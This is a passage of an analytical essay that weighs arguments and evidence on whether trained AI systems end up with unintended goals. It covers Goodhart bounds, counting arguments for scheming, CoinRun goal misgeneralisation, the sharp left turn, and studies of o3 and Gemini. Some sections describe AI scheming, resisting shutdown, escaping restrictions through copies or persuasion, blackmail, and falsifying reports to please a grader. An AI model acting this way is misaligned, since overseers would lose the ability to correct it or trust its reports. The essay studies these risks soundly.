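Bits ≥ (1/p) × [T log₂(T/q) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T)/(1 − q))]

T is the lowest acceptable value, and q is roughly the value people get when the AI pursues an unrelated goal. p is the average chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, for the outcome where that chance is highest. If p is tiny, the designer has to list a huge number of acceptable alternatives, because most of them will be unreachable.

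Whether the bound is alarming depends on the numbers. With T = 0.5, q = 0.01 and p = one in a million, it is about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. Supplying that much information would take at least as many yes-or-no judgements as there are bits, which is a lot of work but not impossible. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to describe millions or billions of outcomes.

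The basic theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. An extension groups similar outcomes, but Marklund and colleagues argue this would hardly help, because similar outcomes are about equally reachable. This is the weakest step in their argument. A particular future, specified down to every log file, is almost impossible to bring about on purpose, but "the grid stays up and nobody tampers with the safety systems" covers a vast number of futures, and a capable agent could nearly always reach one of them. If designers can convey broad categories like this, p is close to 1 and the bound shrinks to a few bits. The hard part is then making sure the AI understands the category as people do, even in strange situations.

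In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson state the boldest version of the idea, Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, which holds that virtually any goal would lead to human extinction if an AI pursued it to the extreme. They take no position on whether this is true. The argument they examine is that people can't specify their values perfectly, that a flawed goal gives an AI reasons to take the world apart for resources, that people would die if it took enough, and that a powerful enough AI would get round any restriction. For example, a robot told to stay inside a chalk circle could persuade someone to act for it, copy itself to a nearby computer or rub out the chalk.

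According to Kovarik and colleagues, a model that could test this argument must meet at least five conditions:

- Its builders must have tried to make it a reasonably accurate picture of reality.
- Things people care about, such as happiness or being alive, must not be basic elements that a designer can simply name in the goal.
- The AI must be able to change or dismantle virtually any part of the environment.
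- Some outcomes must represent human extinction.
- There must be some way round restrictions, through other agents, copies of the AI, physical tampering or possibilities that its designers did not foresee.

By this standard, none of the results above tests the claim. The attributes in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model are just numbers that a designer could name, and no outcome in Gao and colleagues' experiments represents extinction. Kovarik and colleagues suspect that a model meeting every condition would be too complex to analyse, which would make the claim hard to test in advance. Even if the law is true, it applies only in the limit. It doesn't establish how much optimisation would be fatal, or whether any real AI could supply that much.

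### Stopping early, limiting effort and correcting the measure

Several more things have to go wrong before a flawed measure leads to disaster. The finished AI has to pursue the measure itself, which doesn't follow from training that rewarded it. It has to keep going well past the point where further effort stops helping people, and have enough power to act on a large scale. Its success has to compete with something people need to survive or stay in control, and people have to fail to stop it. A chatbot that has learned to write overlong answers, for example, is annoying, but it becomes dangerous only if it starts taking over computers to write longer ones.

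Developers can try to stop before the peak. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, some proxy and some limited amount of optimisation will together do better than the baseline, even if the proxy contains very little information about what people want. This result, which they call Goldilocks' law, doesn't help a developer find the right stopping point. Gao and colleagues could see the peak because they had the gold score, but a developer who has only the proxy sees a number that keeps rising. Stopping early also gives up whatever a more capable system could have achieved, and it doesn't limit how hard the finished agent searches when it is used.

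A penalty on KL divergence also limits how hard the proxy is optimised. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it worked like early stopping and gave no better gold score at the same KL distance, though they caution that this result may depend on their settings. Limiting an AI's side effects is more promising in theory. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the AI leaves every unmentioned attribute exactly as it was, any gain in the score of a suitable proxy is a real gain. In practice, this requires preventing changes to many attributes that nobody has listed.

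Correcting the measure during optimisation addresses the problem more directly. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues calculate the effect of splitting the same total distance into k rounds and training a fresh proxy for each. If the constants stay the same and the distances are additive, the benefit peaks k times as far away and is k times as large there, though they expect this pattern to fail for large k.

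Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also find that regularly updating the proxy can guarantee improvement, at least until the most important attributes matter equally. At each step, the human gives the AI a proxy made up of the attributes that matter most at that moment. The guarantee requires that the AI wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for the human to react. If nothing restricts how the AI raises its score, the safest choice in their model is to switch it off immediately.

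Kovarik and colleagues add that a correction process can itself become a target, since an AI trained continually on human feedback may in effect be maximising human approval over the long term. Correction also works only while people can still change the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that the AI must not interfere with such changes, but an agent that already cares about the flawed proxy, and is powerful enough to resist, would have a reason to interfere.

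## Why expect a trained system to end up with goals nobody intended?

Even a flawless measure of performance would not determine what a trained system wants. Suppose the company agent's developers reward it only for honest profit, and their auditors catch every false entry in the simulated firms. An agent that wants honest profit will get the full reward, but so will one that wants the auditors' approval, or one that wants something unrelated to business and has worked out that good accounts will get it out of the simulator. Training adjusts the weights in response to what the agent does, and all of these agents do the same thing in the simulated firms.

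Defenders of the catastrophe argument have two main reasons for expecting an unintended goal. One is that far more unintended goals than intended ones are consistent with the system's training. The other is the precedent of human evolution, which selected for reproduction but produced humans who want other things.

### Counting the goals that fit

The crudest counting argument compares all possible goals with the few that are safe for people, as MIRI does in its lottery-ticket analogy. Carlsmith (2023) notes in *Scheming AIs* that the same reasoning would prove that nobody can build a car, since most arrangements of car parts are not cars. A count is very weak evidence if it ignores how strongly people select for the right arrangement.

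Carlsmith's own version covers only models that score highly in training. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins. Some high-scoring models want gold coins, some want a thing that always came with the coins in training, such as round gold objects, and some want the reward itself. Others are schemers, which in Carlsmith's sense perform well in training because that is a way to gain power later, for themselves or for other AIs. A schemer might want paperclips, staples or happiness, as long as it wants them over a long enough period. Almost any long-term goal could motivate a schemer, whereas a non-schemer needs quite specific goals to score highly, so in that sense there are "more" high-scoring schemers.

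The strict version of the counting argument is that training will probably produce a schemer unless we have some further reason to expect otherwise. The hazy version is only that the possibility deserves substantial weight, because it could come about in so many ways. Carlsmith relies on the hazy version, which he calls "unprincipled and informal".

He explains his doubts about the strict version with an analogy. Bob went to a restaurant in a town that has, say, ten Chinese restaurants, one Mexican and one Thai. The chance that he ate Chinese food is 83 per cent if we treat every restaurant as equally likely, but 33 per cent if we treat every cuisine as equally likely. Bob presumably chose a cuisine he likes, and we can't tell which one that is from the list of restaurants. Training may likewise favour one kind of model over another, however many models of each kind there are.

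Huge ratios can also matter less than they seem. Carlsmith uses a made-up ratio of 2^100 schemer goals for every other goal, which is about a million trillion trillion to one. If each step of training can halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to cancel that advantage, and a large training run may have more than a million steps. The example shows why the direction in which training pushes could outweigh any plausible count of goals.

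The argument also assumes that scheming works. A schemer usually cooperates with training to protect its goal from being changed, but training continues to change its weights in the meantime. Carlsmith imagines himself stacking bricks in a desert for a million years to earn money for charity, while a machine constantly rewires his brain to make him a better bricklayer. He might well end up preferring different charities, or obsessed with bricks. Weighing all this, he put the chance of scheming at about 25 per cent for a goal-directed model that understands its situation, is somewhat more capable than people, and has had standard training on varied, long, real-world tasks.

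### Why neural networks don't always overfit

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, apply the same reasoning to a question that experiments have already answered. A network overfits when it gets its training examples right but fails on new ones. Their example is a network that learns to add two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, and the researchers who trained the network used 992 problems. The number of ways to fill in all the answers while getting those 992 right is:

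19,999^(100,000,000 − 992)

The number of functions that fit the training examples has about 430 million digits. The share of these functions that gets even half of the new problems right is too small for standard mathematical software to compute. If training picked uniformly among these functions, the network would have no realistic chance of learning to add, but in practice networks do learn to add.

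Some networks fit their training data but do badly on new examples, and they lie close to the networks that ordinary training finds. Researchers have made such networks on purpose by rewarding them for doing poorly on examples outside the training set. In one illustration, ordinary training produced a network that was right on 98.5 per cent of new examples, although it was surrounded by networks that fitted the training data almost perfectly and did little better than guessing on new examples.

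Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possibility equal probability when we have no reason to favour any. The rule gives different answers depending on how we divide up the possibilities. They cite Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. If we pick the chord's two ends at random, the answer is 1/3. If we pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, the answer is 1/2. If we pick the chord's midpoint at random from anywhere in the circle, the answer is 1/4. So "random" has no definite meaning until we specify how the choice is made.

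They also object to treating a goal as a separate component that training could set to anything. In their view, a trained network has a collection of habits, and its "goal" is a description that people apply afterwards. They imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes thousands of plans for an operation and a second model picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. They argue that adding more plans would not make the system blackmail the hospital's managers. It would more likely choose something like cleaning the operating room for ever and never operating. The patients would still go untreated, but the example is a useful correction to the idea that any system with an internal score will scheme for world domination. The objection is weaker against systems that plan as people do. Carlsmith replied that he books a flight to New York because he wants to be there,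 and that this is a perfectly good explanation of his behaviour.

Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is "perhaps 0.1% or less". Refuting an argument for scheming does not by itself justify so low a number, since it only returns us to the probability we assigned before hearing the argument. Belrose and Pope do give some positive evidence, such as that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically in response to a subtle cue that it can now escape. But they discuss this evidence only briefly, even though nearly all of their confidence has to rest on it.

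Turner came to the same view of counting, and he included his own theorems, which count reward functions, among the irrelevant examples. But he limited his claim to models that get pretraining and then a light round of training on human feedback. He still worried about people turning AIs into agents and giving them large projects. He was not discussing models that developers deliberately train to pursue goals on their own, so his reassurance does not cover the company agent.

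### What would make a count informative?

One reply to the overfitting comparison is that it relies on hindsight. Engineers had to learn how to train networks that generalise, and someone who expected early attempts to overfit would often have been right. Nobody has yet had the same practice at preventing scheming. This reply is partly fair, but some of the success came from how networks behave and owed little to engineers' fixes. According to Belrose and Pope, wider networks usually generalise better than narrow ones, which is the reverse of what a uniform count predicts. A more important difference is that engineers can easily detect overfitting by testing the network on examples held back from training, whereas a competent schemer would pass that test.

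Carlsmith replied that the success of neural networks is evidence about scheming only if we know why they succeed. If Bob spends an afternoon playing golf in a town with a thousand cinemas and a hundred golf courses, we learn that he likes golf, but not much about where he eats. If networks generalise because training favours simple solutions, we still need to ask whether a schemer is a simple solution. A schemer need not resemble an overfitted network, since it pursues the same goal before and after release. Carlsmith conceded that his argument isn't rigorous, and said that direct evidence about what training favours could quickly override it.

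In the discussion under Belrose and Pope's essay, defenders proposed a better count, which gives more weight to simpler solutions. If a network's weights contain n bits and a solution fixes only k of them, the other bits can take any value, so:

Number of weight settings that give this solution = 2^(n − k)

Making a solution one bit shorter doubles the number of ways to implement it. An arbitrary table of answers to all four-digit sums takes about 179 megabytes, while a rule for addition takes a tiny fraction of that. Weighting each solution by the number of ways to implement it therefore correctly predicts that a network will learn to add.

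It is less clear which goals a preference for simplicity would favor. One can argue that it favors schemers, because a schemer can have the simplest long-term goal available, whereas a helpful model must have the specific goal of being helpful. Carlsmith thinks this advantage is very small. Any capable model already needs a detailed concept of honesty to understand people, and he roughly estimates that this concept takes up at most a millionth of a large model's capacity. Using it as a goal might take almost no extra capacity. He guesses that the extra reasoning schemers need to keep working out when to behave and when to defect outweighs the advantage of a simpler goal.

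By this stage, counting is doing little of the work. The quantity that matters is a product:

Chance of an unintended goal = number of unintended goals × average chance that training finds each one

To estimate how likely training is to produce an unintended goal, we need a justified probability distribution over the goals training could find, as well as a count of them. If there were a million unintended goals and training had a one-in-ten-million chance of finding each, the total chance would be only 10 per cent. The distribution has to come from experiments or from a theory that has passed experimental tests. One participant in the discussion illustrated this with a biased coin that lands heads 600 times in 1,000. Almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is close to 0.6.

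### What small agents learned

In the best-known experiment on this question, Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). The training levels varied widely, but all ran from left to right and ended at a wall. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still got past obstacles and enemies competently, but it kept running to the end of the level.

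This is called goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The score in CoinRun didn't have the kind of flaw that ruined the boat race in Coast Runners, since only the coin gave points. But in training, going right earned the same points as seeking the coin, and it seems to have been easier to learn.

A follow-up test suggests that the agent had no single goal. Agents of this type have one component that chooses actions and another that estimates future reward. The estimates were highest beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent went through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there. Neither component had learned to value the coin. The one that estimates reward had learned to value the wall, and the one that chooses actions had learned to go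 right.

In another game, the agent earned points for opening chests and needed a key for each. It had trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it could never use, and occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys displayed in its own inventory. It had learned to treat collecting keys as something close to a goal in itself. A company agent trained only in firms short of cash might similarly learn to hoard it.

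So rewarding the right thing does not guarantee that an agent learns to want it. But the CoinRun study is also evidence against the uniform count. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it, and more variation helped further. Many bizarre rules would have fitted those levels too, but the agent mostly learned the intended one.

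The remedy worked because the researchers knew which two goals to separate. In a maze where the cheese was always in the top right corner, the agent learned to go to the corner, and it kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear over quite a large area. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why rare exceptions may not be enough. If only one level in a thousand separates the right goal from the wrong one, an agent with the wrong goal loses at most a thousandth of the available reward, so ordinary training puts little pressure on it to change. The paper proposes training instead on the situations where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. In theory, this guarantees protection against learning the wrong goal if the training is idealised. In experiments, it worked better than ordinary training but sometimes still failed.

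None of these agents could scheme. A scheming model that recognised it was being trained would go for the coin wherever the developers put it, so varying the levels would not expose it. Carlsmith sees more promise in varied training before a model understands its situation, because a model with a long-term goal will then earn less reward whenever it sacrifices present results for that goal.

Researchers have begun to measure what training favours in small experiments. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents to find objects in small mazes. Some were trained on one goal, such as a red cross, and others were later trained on a second. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects, often ones it had never seen, and recorded which it went to. In a group of 108 agents, a single score for each object predicted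 which of two objects an agent would choose more often, with about 90 per cent accuracy on pairs that had not been used to fit the scores. The training had not required the agents to have consistent preferences about unfamiliar objects.

Those preferences depended on the agent's history. Agents usually kept what they had learned to value in the first stage through the second. If both goals were red, the agent came to value red more strongly and learned less about the new shape, because red already led it to the reward. Brown and Young could predict an agent's preferences from a description of its training, using a model with 57 fitted numbers shared by all the agents. A version of the model fitted only to one-stage agents also worked on two-stage agents.

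A counting argument lacks this kind of evidence, but the evidence comes from one type of network in one kind of maze. Even the basic biases may not hold in other settings. Brown and Young's agents tended to respond more to shape than colour. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line and then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it favoured colour over shape, choosing the gem 89 per cent of the time.

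### Evolution and the sharp left turn

Evolution offers a precedent on a much larger scale. Natural selection kept the genes that left the most copies of themselves. It gave people hunger and sexual desire, which led to children in the conditions of the time. Humans later came to understand reproduction but did not adopt it as their purpose. They invented condoms and ice cream, the latter being Yudkowsky and Soares's favourite example, which satisfy those desires whether or not this leads to more children. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that a mature AI's preferences will be "practically impossible to predict". *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) quotes their further conclusion that these preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own".

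Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, uses the precedent of human evolution to predict a "sharp left turn". He expects that an AI will at some point become good at physics, bioengineering and psychology far beyond anything in its training, just as humans reached the Moon without evolution ever selecting for rocket engineers. He also expects that the good behaviour its developers trained into it will not extend as far. In his example, an imaginary company called OpenMind trains an AI to let certain characters remove it from video games and to answer moral questions well. The training seems to have worked until the AI's abilities increase sharply. The AI then understands what it would lose by being shut down, and it stops allowing shutdown.

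Soares argues that skills carry over more readily than goals because many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately. Training therefore keeps pushing a system towards general competence, and nothing pushes it as strongly towards the goals its developers prefer. Yudkowsky makes a similar point in a passage that Steven Byrnes quotes in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*. Training corrects false beliefs because they lead to failed predictions, but it leaves alone a goal that merely coincides with the right one in training, because that goal causes no failures there.

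Yudkowsky's asymmetry is real, but CoinRun shows that developers can reduce it. If some training levels place the coin away from the wall, an agent with the wrong goal fails those levels, and training corrects the goal too. This is harder for new situations, which developers could not include in training because nobody had thought of them. Soares grants that people, unlike natural selection, can foresee difficulties and adjust training, but he did not think the proposals of the time were good enough.

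### Genomes and weights

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, instead attributes the human leap to culture, which let people pass on some of what they learned. In most animals, everything an individual learns dies with it. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one small change to the species' genes. Even if culture preserved only one part in 10,000 of that learning, each generation would hand down the equivalent of about 120,000 updates, and Pope estimates that culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than evolution.

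On this account, human abilities took off because culture removed a peculiar bottleneck that AI developers don't have. Developers spend most of their computing power on one large training run, rather than training millions of separate learners and deleting what each has learned. Pope compares evolution to a car company whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers can learn little from that company about their own risk of explosions. He allows that AI could still advance very quickly, especially by speeding up AI research, but he expects developers to be able to run experiments along the way.

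Pope also rejects the analogy that likens ancestral humans to an AI system in training and modern humans to the same system after release. A modern child's brain learns from rewards and surprises throughout its own life, in a world that already contains ice cream. Pope therefore sees an ancient human and a modern one as two separate training runs of the same design, not as one system whose goals failed to carry over from training to use.

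Barnett and colleagues point to a related difference between evolution and training. Evolution could select only among genomes, which hold far less information than brains and none of what an animal learns in its lifetime. Gradient descent, the usual algorithm for training neural networks, adjusts every weight directly. They think a child's upbringing is a better comparison for training. A child raised where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably come to think so too.

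That difference weakens the prediction of wild unpredictability, but it doesn't remove the problem. Gradient descent can change every weight, but only in response to behaviour, and it had the same full control over the CoinRun agent's weights. The comparison with upbringing is also limited, because a child starts with inherited feelings, such as a concern for what others think, that help them learn what they are taught.

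### The defenders' reply, and what one case can support

Defenders still consider evolution relevant. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that a historical case can still be evidence after we understand how it came about. If people could cite only cases whose exact mechanism recurs in AI, they would have to give up most arguments from precedent, including reassuring ones.

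Byrnes thinks Pope's account of culture leaves out half of it, because progress requires people to pick out the good ideas and keep building on them, as well as pass them on. An AI that could do all of this might go arbitrarily far beyond its training data, as a group of mathematicians can when locked in a building with pens and paper. AI systems have since proved long-open conjectures, so that possibility is no longer remote, at least in fields where a computer can check the answer.

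This also answers part of Pope's point about separate training runs. Humans created most of the new conditions themselves, by inventing things like condoms and video games, and an inventive AI would likewise keep creating options that its developers never tested. Byrnes still agrees that evolution is not a great analogy for AI training and proposes a different one, but he remains mostly pessimistic.

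A more specific lesson from evolution still holds despite these objections. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn stand-ins that are simpler than the real goal or that come up more often. People eat several times a day but have children only a few times in their lives, if at all, so food gives them far more chances to learn. Keys played the same role in the game with the chests. This explanation doesn't depend on genomes, and researchers can test it on neural networks.

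As a precedent, the human case establishes that a process can select hard for one result and produce a general intelligence that understands that result without making it its aim. That refutes anyone who thinks such an outcome impossible. It can't tell us how often the outcome occurs. Suppose we ignore every difference between evolution and AI training, treat all failure rates as equally likely beforehand, and count humans as one failure in one attempt. A standard formula, Laplace's rule of succession, then gives the chance of failure on the next attempt:

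(1 + 1) / (1 + 2) = 2/3

A two-in-three chance of failure would be alarming, but it is far from making success "vanishingly unlikely", and the calculation depends on the same kind of uniform assumption that Belrose and Pope criticise. To get anywhere near certainty, a defender of the argument needs evidence about how training works. One relevant difference from evolution is that a language model has concepts of honesty and helpfulness before anyone starts to reward it for them, whereas our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness for natural selection to turn into a motive.

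## Does learning from human writing weaken the argument?

A language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing before reinforcement learning, so it may begin that stage with human-like motives as well as human concepts. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks this undermines the claim that powerful AI will inevitably seek power. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he describes the reasoning he rejects. In that account, developers train a model in a huge variety of environments, where it writes apps, proves theorems or designs drugs. Gaining power helps in most of them, so the model learns a general tendency to seek power, or a way of thinking about tasks that keeps leading it to do so, and then treats the real world as one more task.

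Amodei objects that pessimists treat "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" as proof. The argument depends on predicting what a model will generalise from millions of environments, and such predictions have often been wrong. He considers one of its most important hidden assumptions to be that a model pursues one narrow goal by whatever means work. According to Amodei, Anthropic's research shows that models inherit a wide range of human-like motives, or "personas", from pretraining. He thinks later training selects among these personas more than it creates a new goal. Training can also teach a model how to do its work, so it doesn't have to derive its methods from the desired result alone.

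If he is right, the company agent was trained on thousands of descriptions of conscientious finance directors, and its later training in simulated firms may mainly bring out that character. But it was also trained on many descriptions of embezzlers, so the later training could bring out their character instead.

Amodei still accepts that a data centre full of AI geniuses would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. He also accepts a weaker version of the worry, in which models develop many strange behaviours for many reasons. Some will be coherent and persistent, and some will be destructive, so a very capable model could end up with behaviour that is both. He expects coherence over long tasks to grow with capability, although the results of the Hot Mess experiments were more mixed.

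Several of Amodei's examples start from human writing. A model might rebel because it has read so many stories about AIs that rebel, or take an argument about animal suffering so far that it decides humanity should die. It might also have a power-hungry personality, like a person who enjoys the idea of being an evil mastermind. Inheriting human motives makes some dangers less likely and creates others. He concludes that misalignment is not "inevitable, or even probable, from first principles", but is a real risk. His objection is a good argument against inevitability, but it doesn't establish how small the risk is, because nobody has measured how often training produces a persona that is both destructive and persistent.

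### Paperclips and staples

Yudkowsky and others reply that the number of goals doesn't matter. An agent with a thousand strange goals can still use more resources, and people benefit only if one of those goals concerns them in the right way.

We can check part of this reply with an agent that likes both paperclips and staples. Each additional one adds less value than the last, and its interest in staples fades faster. If it spends p units of resources on paperclips and s units on staples, let the value it gets be:

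Value = 2√p + ln s

The agent does best when the last unit it spends on paperclips adds as much value as the last unit it spends on staples. That happens when 1/√p = 1/s, so s = √p.

| Total resources | Spent on paperclips | Spent on staples | Staples' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 100 | 10 | 9% |
| 10,100 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| 1,001,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| About a trillion | About a trillion | About a million | 0.0001% |

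The agent has two goals, but once it has abundant resources, it behaves almost exactly like a paperclip maximiser. Adding a third or fourth goal with quickly diminishing returns would make little difference.

This result holds only if the returns diminish at different rates. If the value were 3 ln p + ln s, the agent would spend a quarter of its resources on staples, however many resources it had. If it valued only pairs of one paperclip and one staple, it would split its resources evenly. The calculation also assumes that the agent measures all its goals on one scale and adds up their values. A model whose behavior is driven by different motives in different situations, as Amodei's personas might be, may have no such scale.

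Another assumption is that the agent's motives concern things it can obtain with resources. An aversion to taking other people's property is not such a motive. Suppose the agent has 110 units and could seize more, but counts seizing anything as a loss of 1,000. Going from 110 units to 10,100 would gain it only about 182, so it wouldn't seize them. Going to a trillion units would gain it about two million, so it would. However, if the aversion removes theft from the options it considers at all, no quantity of paperclips would lead it to steal. Whether training produces aversions that can be outweighed is an empirical question, and the answer doesn't depend on the number of goals.

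The table is less favourable to the reply if we look at amounts instead of shares. The share spent on staples collapses, but the amount rises from 10 units to a million. If we replace staples with the welfare of living people, the agent spends far more on them as it gets richer, and it has a reason not to destroy them for paperclips. So even a minor motive could save humanity, provided it is a concern for actual people and survives training intact. Yudkowsky and Soares expect any such concern to come out distorted, as in their ice cream example. A distorted concern for happy people might be easier to satisfy with something other than the people who now exist. Amodei's point about pretraining gives some reason to expect less distortion, since models learn what people care about from people's own accounts. The dispute is then about the content of the inherited motives, and both sides need evidence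 about that.

### Imitation or consequentialism

Byrnes, in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026; ASI is artificial superintelligence), accepts that today's language models are not ruthless by default, but is still far more pessimistic than Amodei. He begins by noting that an AI choosing actions at random would almost never found a successful company or invent a new science. If an AI does such things, something must explain how it finds the right actions, and he thinks only two explanations work in practice.

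An AI can choose its actions by imitation or by consequentialism. In imitation, developers train a model to predict what a skilled person would do, and the model then does it. It will usually behave about as decently as the people it imitates. In consequentialism, the AI has goals and searches for actions that achieve them. Byrnes argues that this search makes innocent goals ruthless. In his examples, "It's good if the human is happy" becomes a reason to drug the human, and "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying".

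His argument then divides into two cases:

- Language models continue to get their abilities mainly from imitation. In that case they never get far beyond what people have written, and somebody eventually builds superintelligence in another way, using consequentialism.
- Somebody finds a way for language models to go far beyond human knowledge. In that case the models must be drawing on consequentialism too.

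Byrnes thinks language models will probably stay limited. Either way, he expects superintelligence to be ruthless unless someone invents a way to prevent that.

#### How far can imitation go?

The natural objection is that people invent things, so a good enough imitator of people should too. One commenter on the essay argued that perfect imitators of prehistoric humans would eventually invent writing. The commenter said the question is whether a model can learn by imitation both whatever process people use to make discoveries and the decency of the people who use it.

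Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which millions of language models are sealed in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years. He asks whether they would come out with new sciences, as humanity did after prehistoric times with no outside help. To do that, they would have to keep deciding which new ideas are worth building on. If they kept whatever seemed right, he argues, errors would pile up. They would need some test of success, which he says amounts to a goal. As they learned more from that test, the influence of human writing would fade.

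He also distinguishes learning a subject from learning how to learn. A model that studied the diaries of 1,000 people learning category theory, a branch of mathematics, would know category theory and the usual beginners' mistakes, but he doubts that it would learn the general process of making sense of something new. He thinks notes can't replace that process. If people who had never seen linear algebra took turns working on it for an hour each, passing their notes to the next person, none of them would have time to absorb the ideas well enough to extend them.

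AI's mathematical discoveries in autumn 2026 bear on this dispute. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about which approximations computers can find efficiently. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. A month earlier, OpenAI had published a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which about 10,000 AI agents found in 88 hours. Mathematicians dispute how much credit for the method belongs to earlier human work, but large numbers of agents sharing their progress evidently achieve more than Byrnes's hourly relay suggests.

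These results show that such models can do more than rearrange what people have already worked out. They don't yet refute Byrnes, who is talking about inventing one new field after another without human input, because people had posed both problems and built the fields they belong to. Mathematics also has an unusually clear test of success, since a computer can check a proof. The results therefore fit his claim that discovery needs some ground truth, and they leave open how much AI could discover where no such check exists.

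The same results create a difficulty for the other half of his argument, because if models made these discoveries by consequentialism, they should already have become more ruthless. Misbehaviour in tests is some evidence that they have, but it falls well short of the general ruthlessness he predicts. Perhaps models can discover a great deal with only moderate consequentialism, or perhaps consequentialism brings less ruthlessness than he thinks. Byrnes can answer that nobody has used it to its full extent yet. But he doesn't specify how far beyond human knowledge a model would have to go, while staying decent, to refute his argument.

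#### Does consequentialism make an AI ruthless?

People pursue goals, and together they invented all of science, yet most of them are not sociopaths. Byrnes attributes this to evolved social instincts, and says that nobody knows how to build an equivalent into an AI. So consequentialism produces ruthlessness only when nothing else in the system restrains it. The question is whether motives learned from people could provide that restraint.

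One commenter thought it more than 50 per cent likely that they could. Developers would train a model to have the kind of good character that many scientists and entrepreneurs have, and would repeat that training as the model went on learning. The repetition matters because of Byrnes's worry about dilution. If a model's original training counts as one unit of experience and it later adds 99 units aimed purely at success, human writing accounts for 1 per cent of what it has learned. If a tenth of every later unit is character training instead, human writing and character training together never fall below a tenth of the total. Whether a tenth would be enough depends on what happens when success and good character conflict, which this calculation doesn't cover.

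Other commenters asked why imitation and the pursuit of a goal should be the only two explanations for impressive feats. People learn a great deal by noticing things that surprise them, which is neither. Real systems can also combine imitation with the pursuit of a goal. A model could search for plans and score them partly by whether a decent person would carry them out. Byrnes expects a powerful search to find plans that merely look decent, which is another case of the problem of imperfect measures. That risk is serious, but it depends on how well the model judges decency and how strongly the search optimizes against that judgement.

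In *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate*, published in June, Byrnes (2026) deliberately caricatured the positions of Yudkowsky and Soares and of "LLM people", who focus on large language models. He objects to both positions. The two sides disagree partly because they have different kinds of AI in mind. Byrnes had said in February that his own work concerns "brain-like" AI that learns mainly by reinforcement, and that such AI could differ from a language model as much as a frogfish differs from a human. Evidence that language models inherit decent motives tells us little about such AI, but it matters a great deal if superintelligence is developed from the models that companies are training now.

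### What reinforcement learning does to inherited motives

Those models get more and more reinforcement learning after pretraining on human writing. Amodei's view implies that reinforcement learning mostly selects from what the model has already learned. Experiments on reasoning give this some support. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to use different strategies from its pretraining data for different problems, and that choosing between those strategies sometimes contributes more than improving them. But a strategy for solving problems isn't a motive, and a model could keep the strategies it learned from humans while using them for different ends.

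Models also inherit traits from other models. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied a version of Google's Gemini after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. They traced two of its traits, confusion about dates and a tendency to blackmail in a highly contrived test, largely to the model that had written the examples. For some small sets of prompts, the trait disappeared when a different model wrote the answers, but not when the prompts were deleted. So a company can pass a motive it never noticed from one model to another, and filtering out the visibly bad examples may not prevent this.

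Højmark and colleagues' study of OpenAI's o3 provides the most direct evidence of how reinforcement learning affects a model's motives. During training, o3's willingness to break a promise to a supervisor came to depend heavily on what it believed its grader rewarded. In a second test, where the model could falsify reports to a regulator, its beliefs about the grader again mattered far more late in training than early on.

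The researchers gave the model its beliefs through training documents because a capable model might disbelieve a strange claim in a prompt, or recognise it as a test. They also had to make the preferences of two authorities conflict. In an early experiment, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law favoured a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must support European law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that believes only that its grader likes something may assume that users like it.

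Most of the study used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Højmark and colleagues paired up four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, European law. For each of four stages of the run, they retrained 36 copies of the model, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of authorities and two opposite sets of beliefs. As training went on, the model increasingly sided with the grader, but its behaviour changed comparatively little in conflicts between two other authorities. This makes it unlikely that later versions had simply become more responsive to authority in general.

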